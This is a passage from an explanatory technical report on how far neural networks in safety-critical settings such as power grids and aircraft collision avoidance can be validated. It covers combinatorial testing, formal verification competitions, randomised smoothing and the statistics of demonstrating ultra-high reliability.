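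The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of factors. A tutorial by SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, gives the example of ten on/off factors, which have 1,024 combinations. Ten factors form 120 trios, each with eight possible settings, so a three-way array has to cover 960 settings. Each test covers one setting of every trio, so at least eight tests are needed, and 13 are enough.

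According to NIST, the number of tests in a t-way array is roughly proportional to vᵗ log n for n factors with v values each. Going from 10 factors to 100 therefore only doubles the number of tests, while going from five values per factor to ten multiplies the size of a three-way array by eight. NIST has generated test sets for more than 2,000 factors but advises keeping each factor to fewer than about ten values. The transformer model with whole-number inputs is poorly suited to this method because a pairwise array must include every combination of its 41 temperatures and 61 loads, which requires at least 2,501 tests.

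Records of past failures support stopping at a small t. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarises NIST's studies from 1999 to 2004, which found that one or two factors caused most software failures and that progressively fewer failures involved three or more. SBA Research has charted the evidence for medical devices, web browsers and servers, a NASA database and network security software. NIST reports in *Combinatorial testing* that it has never seen a failure that needed more than six factors.

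If every failure involves at most t factors, a t-way array can trigger all of them, provided that the testers chose the right factors and values. NIST therefore describes arrays that cover all four- to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but it adds "within reason" and warns that they aren't guaranteed to find every defect. In several studies, such arrays detected every fault that exhaustive testing had found.

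Pairwise testing alone is much less dependable. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites studies in which it could find from 50% to 97% of faults. But in ten trial projects, teams using it found every defect that teams choosing tests by hand had found, and in five projects they found more.

Records of past failures contain only failures that happened and that somebody traced to a cause. If eight independent conditions each hold in one case out of ten, all eight hold together in one case out of 100 million, so a fault that needs all eight would seldom appear in a bug report.

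According to NATS, the UK flight-planning failure required six attributes of the plan to coincide, which is just within NIST's limit. But a six-way array would have included that plan only if the testers had listed "two waypoints share a code" as a factor. The alarm failure of August 2003 depended on millisecond timing, which few testers would list as a factor.

### Does the evidence carry over to neural networks?

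Failures in conventional software involve few factors, plausibly because most branches in the code depend on few conditions. SBA Research's tutorial counted the conditions in 7,685 "if" and "while" expressions from avionics software and found a distribution similar to that of the number of factors in failures of untested software. A programmer writes "if the oil is above 80 °C and the switch is off", which has two conditions, and rarely writes a line with nine. A fault in one branch appears when that branch's few conditions hold, whatever the other inputs are.

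In a neural network, by contrast, each first-layer unit typically combines all the inputs, so a single unit can respond to a combination of every factor. With ten on/off inputs, for example, the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀ − 9) outputs 1 when all ten are on and 0 in the other 1,023 cases. The array of 13 tests activates this unit only if one of the tests happens to have every input on, and a six-way array doesn't guarantee such a test either.

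Experiments are needed to show whether trained networks often behave like this. Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2024), from the University of Texas at Arlington and NIST, tested the idea that a model's predictions usually depend on a few features. They estimated how much each feature contributed to a prediction, then looked for the smallest group that determined it. On three data sets, covering incomes, mushrooms and breast cancer, a subset of the features determined most predictions. However, the study tested logistic regression, boosted decision trees and support vector machines, but no neural networks. The exceptions could also include the rare predictions that testers worry about, and the features that determine an ordinary prediction may not be the ones that trigger a failure.

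Neural networks respond to combinations of inputs. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) shows an object detector's output for four scenes that differ only in the type and colour of a vehicle and the colour of a pedestrian's trousers. In two scenes with the same type of vehicle, changing the colours altered the size of the box the detector drew. This supports testing combinations, but four scenes are too few to show how many factors must combine to cause a failure. *TestifAI* (2026), which proposes another method for testing deep-learning systems, still lists the role of low-order interactions (those between only a few factors) as an assumption.

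What an array guarantees also depends on how testers define the factors. *M³-Test* (2026) illustrates this with models that answer questions about images. Suppose the image and the question each have 20 altered versions, made from five kinds of change at four levels. If the two factors are "image version" and "question version", pairwise coverage takes all 400 combinations. If the tester instead treats kind and level as separate factors for both the image and the question, there are four factors, and as few as 25 tests may be enough. Both test sets have complete pairwise coverage, but the smaller one omits most combinations of image version and question version.

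Continuous inputs are a further problem because testers have to divide them into bins before building an array. If they split the temperature into three equal bins and pick a random value from the middle one, the chance of hitting the 30 MW spike near 20.2 °C is 2.4%. The array ensures that the bins occur together, but it does not show how steeply the output changes within a bin.

Some researchers have applied combinatorial testing to the neurons inside a network. DeepCT, introduced in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018), measures how many combinations of active and inactive neurons the tests have produced within a layer. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, notes that this can require a lot of computation for large models. The benefit is also uncertain. *M³-Test* cites an evaluation in which raising neuron coverage did not reliably reveal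 more defects, and it assesses its own test sets by the failures they expose.

Life-critical aviation software has to pass tests based on the structure of its code, but these tests don't work for neural networks. Kuhn, in *Assured Autonomy*, a talk for the NRC, argued for measuring coverage of the inputs instead, which doesn't require knowing the software's structure. In Kuhn's example, four tests of four on/off inputs cover 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, or 79%. The tester can then target the five missing pairs.

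The same measure can compare training data with the conditions a model will meet. Kuhn described models that detect aeroplanes in satellite images, using 21,151 images from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. A model trained on the larger southern set did worse on northern images, but one trained on the smaller northern set did not lose accuracy on southern images. The researchers divided the values of each of 12 image features into three bins. About 12% of the pairs of values in the northern set were missing from the southern set, but only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern set. This difference could explain the result, but it is a single comparison and the explanation was proposed after the result was known.

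For the transformer, such a count would show that the records contain no hot, overcast days. Adding one might not be enough. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, point out that many conventional faults appear the first time the right combination is tested, whereas a model learns from how often a combination appears in its training data. With one hot, overcast day among thousands of others, the combination might count as covered but barely affect the model's weights. In their pilot study, which used classical algorithms on one data set, adding more data did not always remove the effects of an imbalance.

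Researchers also disagree about whether input coverage predicts accuracy. Li and colleagues argued that coverage does not correlate with error on natural inputs, and that dividing inputs into bins creates a space with few natural inputs and many adversarial ones. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) reports that coverage and error were correlated on a standard set of handwritten digits. This result answers the first argument for one simple task but does not address the second.

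None of these studies measures how many factors it takes to make a neural network fail, the figure needed to justify calling the tests "effectively exhaustive". For autonomous systems, NIST researchers Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues make a weaker claim in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (2024), that concepts from combinatorial testing "can add confidence". For a neural network in a plant, a covering array is a good way to choose tests and find gaps in the data, but passing every test in it is no substitute for testing every combination of inputs.

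### Testing a stand-in

Some cases are too dangerous or expensive to run even once. A utility can't overload a town's transformer on a 40 °C day to see what a new controller will do. In *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems* (2024), Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues at NIST and Penn State University propose testing a similar but less critical system instead.

The process has five phases. Engineers first assess how critical the AI system is. They then look for a proxy that matches it in physical environment, purpose, operating characteristics, algorithms and development techniques. Next, they run ordinary use cases on both systems to check that the two behave alike. They then write misuse cases, ranked by how serious the consequences would be, and finally run them. In the main example, a robot vacuum cleaner stands in for an autonomous vehicle to test obstacle avoidance,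 with a robot weed killer and a robot lawnmower as steps in between.

Laplante and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy is unlikely to cover everything and that the method depends on measuring similarity. They also note that confidence in the results depends on equivalent training data, which may be impossible to obtain. Their worked example shows that the similarity measurement still needs much work. The vacuum cleaner and the weed killer have identical entries on all five dimensions, and the vacuum cleaner gets the maximum score of 9 for risk to people, the same as the autonomous vehicle.

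Non-linearity makes it particularly hard to infer how a critical system will behave from tests on a proxy. A neural network that passes a test at one input may fail at an input 0.2 °C away, so the result is even weaker evidence about a different network with different weights. Even if both systems handle the tested use cases alike, they may differ in the extreme cases that the proxy is meant to predict and that nobody can run on the critical system. A failure in the proxy can still reveal a type of fault to look for in the critical system, and engineers can use that result without first proving the two systems equivalent.

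## What can be proved without running every input?

A grid of tests for ten inputs can need about 10¹⁷ points because each test covers only a small cell. Formal verification instead covers a whole region in one calculation. A program called a verifier uses the network's weights to work out limits on the output that hold for every input in the region.

### How a verifier works

An engineer specifies a region of inputs and a property that the output must have throughout it. For the transformer network, the region might be all valid temperatures, loads and solar outputs, and the property might be that the forecast never exceeds 108 MW. The verifier searches for an input that breaks the property, and either proves that none exists, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time before doing either.

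A network with two ReLU units is small enough to work through by hand. Both inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between 0 and 1, and the engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The simplest method calculates a range for each quantity in turn. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so both ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper limit of 2 is correct but too loose to prove that y stays below 1.5. No input gives 2, because the first unit reaches 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the second only when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The method misses this because it calculates each unit's range separately.

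The verifier therefore splits the region in two. Where x₁ is at least x₂, the second unit outputs zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. Where x₂ is larger, the first unit outputs zero and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two halves cover the whole square, so y never exceeds 1 and the property holds. If the engineer had asked for a proof that y never exceeds 0.8, the verifier could have returned x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 as a counterexample.

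Tighter limits reduce the need to split. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing both units with their lines gives (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. The inputs cancel, leaving an upper limit of 1, which proves the same result without splitting. The CROWN method carries lines like these through a network layer by layer.

Lines can still give a bound far above the true maximum. For the function whose spike lay between the inputs of 101 passed tests, separate ranges give an upper bound of 247.5 and lines reduce it only to about 125, although the true maximum is 1. Once the verifier splits the input range at 0.501, 0.505 and 0.509, every piece is linear and it finds the peak exactly. An engineer who asked whether the network ever differs from the transformer formula by more than 1 MW would get 20.2 °C as a counterexample.

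### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs could in principle require checking 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means there is probably no method that is fast for every network, since nobody has found one that is always fast for any NP-complete problem.

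Their proof builds logic gates out of ReLUs. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Gates like this can turn any puzzle from a well-known family of hard logic puzzles into a network and a property to verify. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve all those puzzles quickly.

The result concerns the worst case, and many networks are easier to verify. The Reluplex algorithm splits a unit only after repeated attempts to avoid splitting it. The researchers often found that splitting about 10% of the units determined whether all the others were on or off.

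"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" tests its verifier on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had used a lookup table of more than 2 GB, and there was concern that certified aircraft hardware lacked the memory for it. A set of 45 neural networks could replace the table in less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier specialised verifiers had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units. Each takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It then scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

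Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on most of the 45. The 171 checks produced 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and five timeouts. They proved for 42 networks that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. The work was slow, with the 41 successful proofs of one property taking about 110 hours in total. Larger input regions also took much longer to check. At one test point, proving that the advice stayed the same took six seconds when the inputs could change by 0.01, but four hours when they could change by 0.1.

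Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 broke a rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, and the researchers reported that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, so the rule was wrong in these cases. The remaining counterexample was a real disagreement with the lookup table. Simulations had also found it, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

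### How much current verifiers can solve

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares verifiers on the same problems and on computers of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 verifiers. The main track had 3,373 checks in 24 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised linear bounds with splitting, solved 94% of the checks.

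| Benchmark | Checks | Proofs | Counterexamples | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| AC optimal power flow | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Sentence classification | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers trained to be robust | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
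| All 24 benchmarks | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

Most of the ACAS Xu checks took the winner less than three seconds, although faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement since 2017.

People proposed these problems because they were interesting for verifiers, and some removed the easy cases first, so the 94% doesn't estimate how many real networks engineers could verify. The selection also changes from year to year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a main track of only 16 benchmarks, so the overall shares for the two years aren't comparable.

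A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. PyRAT, the third-placed tool in the 2026 competition, solved 15 of 18 checks on the largest network, which had 138 million weights. Some of those checks changed only a single pixel of an image. PyRAT solved only 8 of 80 checks on a network with 275 weights, where the task was to prove that a drone's controller is stable across a range of positions and speeds.

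Verifiers are themselves programs with bugs. Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty for a wrong answer or an invalid or missing counterexample. The winner had one, the fourth-placed tool had 94, and a tool with a last-minute bug had 955. The organisers can check a counterexample by running that input through the network, but they usually discover a wrong proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

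On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 checks, while no other tool managed more than 123. ACT may be better at this task, but it also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. This benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. The organisers want to eventually require every tool to output its proof in a form that others can check. Until then, a utility can reduce the risk of relying on a false proof by running two independently written verifiers.

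### Guarantees for power grids

Grid operators regularly solve the optimal power flow problem, which means finding the generator settings that meet demand at the lowest cost while keeping generators, voltages and power lines within their limits. A neural network trained on solved examples can give an approximate answer much faster, but that answer may break some of the limits. A verifier can calculate how badly the network's answers could break them.

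Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, introduced the first such guarantees, for grids of up to 300 buses. They used a yes-or-no variable to represent whether each ReLU is on, then used an optimisation program to find the largest violation anywhere in the input region. This violation was up to ten times as large as conventional methods had found, and it lay at the edge of the training load range. Training a network on a wider range of loads than it would meet in service therefore reduced the worst violation.

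Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, added the grid's physical equations to the training of neural networks and obtained smaller worst-case violations than with ordinary networks. They studied DC optimal power flow, which replaces the real power flow equations with a linear approximation.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, moved to the full non-linear equations and to grids of 57 to 793 buses. Their training penalises both errors on the examples and the worst violation that CROWN calculates for the whole input region, in which each load can vary between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. After training, they used α,β-CROWN to find tighter bounds on the violation. A verifier only checks whether a given bound holds, so they searched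 for the smallest one they could prove. For example, if the verifier proves that a generator never exceeds its limit by more than 8 MW, the program tries 4 MW, then 6 MW if it finds a counterexample at 4 MW. The program treats a timeout as a failed proof, so the final bound may be too high but never too low.

The researchers compared two designs:

- A "power network" predicts the generator settings, and a conventional program calculates the rest of the grid's state. This was 40 to 140 times as fast as solving the original problem. CROWN can't carry its limits through the conventional program, so the guarantees cover only the generators.
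- A "voltage network" predicts the voltage at every bus. It was about 6,800 to 60,000 times as fast, and the verifier could check every type of limit. However, the predicted voltages may not quite match the actual demand, and the researchers accepted a mismatch of up to 1% across the system.

For the power networks, the new training cut the guaranteed worst violation of the generators' power limits by at least 55%. It cut the worst violation of their voltage limits to at most 0.1 of the nominal voltage on every grid, and to zero on the 118-bus grid. A violation of 0.1 would still be serious. Parker's small test grid had a lower voltage limit of 0.94, so the voltage would fall to 0.84. The true worst case may be smaller, because 0.1 is the tightest bound the search could prove. Even so, "verified" here does not mean that the network always respects the grid's limits.

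Each check in the VNN-COMP 2026 power-flow benchmark varies the loads around one known case instead of covering the whole operating range. The networks have 22 to 402 inputs, and the time limit averages ten minutes per check. The benchmark's designers had adjusted the checks until a standard adversarial attack found no violations, but the winning verifier still found six.

### What a proof leaves open

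Like a model checker, a verifier can check only properties that someone has written in mathematical form. Engineers at Collins Aerospace wrote three types of property for the network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts. Small changes in the sensor readings should have little effect on the estimate, a steady shift in the readings should move the estimate in only one direction, and certain ranges of readings should give estimates within an expected range. These requirements are sensible, but an inaccurate network could satisfy all of them. Similarly, a network that forecasts 74 MW every day would satisfy a requirement that forecasts never exceed 108 MW. Nobody can write down the property that the forecast matches the town's load, because nobody has an exact formula for that load.

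Proving a property of a control loop also requires a model of the system being controlled. The drone benchmark uses a second neural network, trained to imitate the drone's motion. A proof of stability applies to this model of the drone, so someone also has to measure how closely the real drone matches it.

The choice of input region is just as important. Giraud and colleagues' guarantees do not cover a night when a load falls to 50% of its nominal value. A guard can reject such inputs, but the operator then needs another way to run the grid. Their calculations also use the electrical properties of a particular set of lines, so a new proof is needed if a line fails. But a region that lets every load vary independently includes combinations that never occur together, and the worst violation may be in one of them.

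An input can also be inside the region covered by the proof after real-world conditions have changed. If a load forecaster's properties had been proved for all ordinary inputs, they would still have held during the lockdowns of spring 2020, but the model would have forecast too much demand.

Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Many verifiers are designed for exact arithmetic, but the plant's computer rounds its results, and the verifier may introduce rounding errors of its own. Katz and colleagues used ordinary computer arithmetic because exact arithmetic was at least ten times slower, and they acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee correct results.

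In VNN-COMP 2026, the organisers ran every counterexample through one fixed version of the software. If the output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool received its points, but the organisers did not treat the result as disproving another tool's proof. Engineers can often avoid this problem by leaving a margin for rounding. If they can show that rounding never moves the transformer forecast by more than 0.1 MW, proving a limit of 107.9 MW guarantees 108 MW. They have to repeat the proof if they later compress the weights, because compression creates a different network.

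Large language models are much further from being verifiable. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP use the same basic design, but they have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights. Their designers kept them small because transformers are hard to verify. Even so, the winner left 77 of the 200 checks unsolved.

The sentence benchmark comes closer to language but avoids most of the difficulty. A language model converts each sentence into numbers, and the verifier checks only the separate network, with about 4,000 weights, that classifies them. To define a region, the designers generated rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box around the resulting numbers. The box contains points that may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample in it may be harmless. A new rewording may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

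A model that writes text is harder to verify because it chooses words in sequence and each choice changes the next input. Someone would also have to express a requirement such as "the summary leaves out no important alarm" as a formula. *ZonoGPT* (2026), from one of the competing teams, works towards a verification method for large GPT models.

### Guarantees from added noise

Engineers can add noise on purpose to obtain a guarantee, although randomness usually makes a model harder to validate. Suppose the utility runs the network with the hidden spike many times for each forecast, adds a different random error to the temperature each time, and averages the results. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 °C, most runs miss the spike, which is 0.32 °C wide at its base. The average is at most about 1.9 MW too high, instead of 30 MW. The linear part of the forecast does not change, because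 the random errors cancel out.

Averaging also limits how steep the model can be. If a network's output always lies between 0 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the slope of the average cannot exceed about 0.4/σ, whatever the weights are. Engineers therefore set this limit when they choose σ.

Randomised smoothing applies this idea to classifiers, which choose between categories. Suppose a network reads 100 temperature sensors on a transformer and reports either "normal" or "faulty". The smoothed version makes 10,000 copies of the readings, adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C to every reading in each copy, and reports the more common answer. If 9,800 copies give "normal", the utility can be 99.9% confident that the probability of getting "normal" with such errors is at least 97.5%.

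A small change in the real readings moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the share of "normal" answers can fall only so far. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how far for noise that follows a normal distribution. With two categories, the answer cannot change as long as the total change in the readings is smaller than

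R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the guaranteed share, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For 97.5% this is 1.96, so R is 0.5 × 1.96 = 0.98 °C. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the sensor readings. The smoothed classifier would therefore still output "normal" if one sensor were wrong by almost 0.98 °C, or if all 100 were wrong by almost 0.098 °C each.

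The method needs only the network's answers, so it works on networks that are too large or complicated for a verifier. Cohen and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and guaranteed that the network's answers for 49% of test images would stay correct under any total change below 0.5, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. At the time, no other method had produced such guarantees on ImageNet. Such changes are small. If a total change of 0.5 is spread evenly over an image with 150,528 colour values, each value shifts by about a third of a single brightness level out of 255.

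The guarantee also requires 10,000 runs for each decision in the transformer example, and it covers only the smoothed classifier, so the plant has to use that instead of the original. More noise allows a larger R only if the network still gives consistent answers, and too much noise hides real faults. The guarantee for a given set of readings has up to a 0.1% chance of being false. Normally distributed noise of equal size on every input protects equally in all directions, which may not suit a plant with both precise and imprecise sensors. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions with differently shaped noise, as well as work that found limits to the method.

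A stable answer may still be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same calculation to measure the strength of attacks on smoothed classifiers. It calculates how far an adversarial input can be changed with the classifier still guaranteed to give the same wrong answer. If the transformer classifier labels a fault as normal operation, smoothing can guarantee that it will give the same wrong label to every reading within a certain distance.

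## How much can statistical testing show about rare failures?

A proof can show that the transformer forecast never exceeds 108 MW, but it can't show how often the forecast for the town is wrong. Statistical testing can estimate this by running the model on a random sample of the cases it will handle in service. The number of tests needed depends on how rare the failures have to be, not on how complicated the model is, so the same calculation applies to a one-line formula and a language model.

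### How many tests are enough

Suppose the utility counts a forecast as a failure if it is more than 15 MW too low, and wants this to happen on fewer than one day in 10,000. If the failure probability is p, the model passes one test with probability 1 − p and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants an inadequate model to have only a small chance of passing them all. For a confidence level C, that chance is 1 − C, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives

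n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is at most p = 1 in 10,000, a tester needs 29,956 tests without a failure. At this confidence level, the number of tests needed is roughly 3/p when p is small. At 99% confidence, the tester needs 46,050 tests. The meter on the transformer supplies one correct answer a day to check the model against, so 29,956 tests would take 82 years.

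The 95% confidence level means that a model with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or worse has at most a 5% chance of passing. The probability that a passing model is good enough also depends on how likely it was to be good beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%. Even a model ten times better than required has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 29,956 tests and so being rejected. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 47,400 tests at the same confidence level.

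For equipment that runs continuously, engineers specify a failure rate per hour. If the rate is λ, the chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when t is about 3/λ. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence therefore takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

Industry does ask for rates like this. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for electronic safety functions. It sets one scale for functions that act only occasionally, such as disconnecting an overheating transformer, and another for those in frequent or continuous use. The table also lists how much failure-free testing is needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a function meets the upper limit of each band.

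| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 29 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 299 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 342 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,420 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,200 years |

The limits apply to the whole safety function, including its sensors and switches, so the software may have to be more reliable than the table suggests. Even so, the figures in the demand column look achievable. A simulator that runs one demand a minute would finish the SIL 4 tests in three weeks. Testing a single copy of any system cannot reach the figures in the last column. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, but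 also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Records of past service have the same limit. The alarm software that froze before the 2003 blackout had run for over three million hours without triggering the bug, according to its vendor. By the formula, that record supports a failure rate below one in a million hours. At that rate, 100 copies of the software would together still have about one such failure a year.

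### The 1993 arguments

Two 1993 papers examined whether any other method could close this gap. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

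Reliability growth models extrapolate from the failures that programmers have already found and fixed. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Redundancy does not shorten the testing needed to show that a system is ultra-reliable, unless its components are known to fail independently. Suppose three teams each write a version of the same program, and the system fails only if at least two versions fail together. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two fail together about three times in a trillion runs, or about 10⁻⁸ times per hour at one run a second. Without independence, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about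 10⁻² per hour. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testers could show that joint failures are rare enough only by running the versions together long enough to observe them, which takes as long as testing a single ultra-reliable program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior beliefs could conclude from a perfect record. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

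t₀ / (t₀ + t)

For the observer, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and it would need a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more. Fixing bugs during testing has diminishing returns because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In tests of one command and control system, the total running time was 6,380 units at the 40th failure and 74,364 at the 130th, almost 12 times as much, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 units to 1,054.

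Mechanical engineers can shorten a test by overloading a part, because a beam that holds twice its rated load will almost certainly hold the rated load. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software usually has no such measure of stress. Its failures come from particular combinations of events. Similarly, the forecasting network with the hidden spike fails at 20.2 °C but not at 40 °C.

A developer's good record also adds only limited confidence. If all ten systems built with a method have succeeded, and the observer had no prior view of the method, the chance that the next one succeeds is 11/12, leaving about an 8% risk of failure. Combining such a record with failure-free testing gives more confidence than either alone, but they judged the gain too small to reach 10⁻⁹.

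### Starting from earlier evidence

Strong evidence from before the test can still reduce the number of tests needed. Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use this evidence without claiming more than it supports. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure probability is at most one in a million". Many sets of beliefs are consistent with this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

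Suppose the requirement is a failure probability of at most p, the stricter target is ε, and the assessor's belief that the model meets the target is θ. In the worst case, a good model only just meets the target and a bad one only just misses the requirement, because failure-free tests then do least to tell them apart. After n tests without a failure, the assessor's confidence is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

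Suppose a system is required to fail no more than once in 10,000 uses, and its target is one failure in a million. Without any prior belief about the system, an assessor needs 29,956 tests with no failures to be 95% confident that it meets the requirement. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the system meets the target needs only about 7,550, while one who starts out 10% sure needs about 51,900.

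*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to autonomous vehicles. By the classical formula, the vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that they cause no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. The requirement falls to 69 million miles if the assessor is already 90% sure that the vehicles are 100 times safer than human drivers, and rises to 476 million if the assessor is only 10% sure.

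The saving therefore depends on what justifies the 90% belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this on a relatively simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Such a belief would be much harder to justify for a neural network alone. The method also can't support a claim stricter than the target, however long the test lasts.

The assessor's prior beliefs can determine whether later successes restore confidence after a single failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a classifier that decides whether to override a vehicle's planned movement, using illustrative numbers such as 90% prior confidence in a failure probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. The classifier can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the assessor's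 prior beliefs allow that a good classifier never intervenes needlessly, one needless intervention rules out such a classifier, and in the worst case no number of later successes restores the lost confidence. If the assessor can justify a tiny minimum probability for each kind of failure, a finite number of successes is enough to restore it.

An assessor whose log records the failure but not its type can also regain confidence after a finite number of successes. The less detailed log therefore leads to a more optimistic conclusion, even though the assessor is trying to be cautious.

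### Simulating more cases and choosing them better

Computers have become much faster since 1993. If 1,000 of them each simulate 100 demands a second, they can run 3 billion demands in just over eight hours, enough to support a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per demand. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that very extensive simulated testing had become feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulator and the test oracle are right. If the simulator has a 1% chance of leaving out a condition that makes the model fail, running more simulations won't reduce that chance.

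Butler and Finelli had already found that systems that receive inputs less often take less time to test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month needs 16 days of testing to meet their requirement, while one that receives an input every minute needs 1,900 years. But systems that receive few inputs usually take longer to process each one, and someone or something has to check every answer.

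Testers can also search for failures directly. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two directed search methods found rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system, where ordinary random simulation had found none. Such a search shows that failures exist, but to estimate how often they would occur in service, testers must correct for having focused on conditions where failures were likely.

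Importance sampling makes this correction. Suppose the transformer forecaster fails on 1% of days above 35 °C and never on other days, and a simulator supplies the true load. Five days a year are that hot, so the overall failure probability is 1.4 in 10,000. In 10,000 tests that follow the operational profile, the tester can expect 137 hot days and one or two failures, too few for a reliable estimate.

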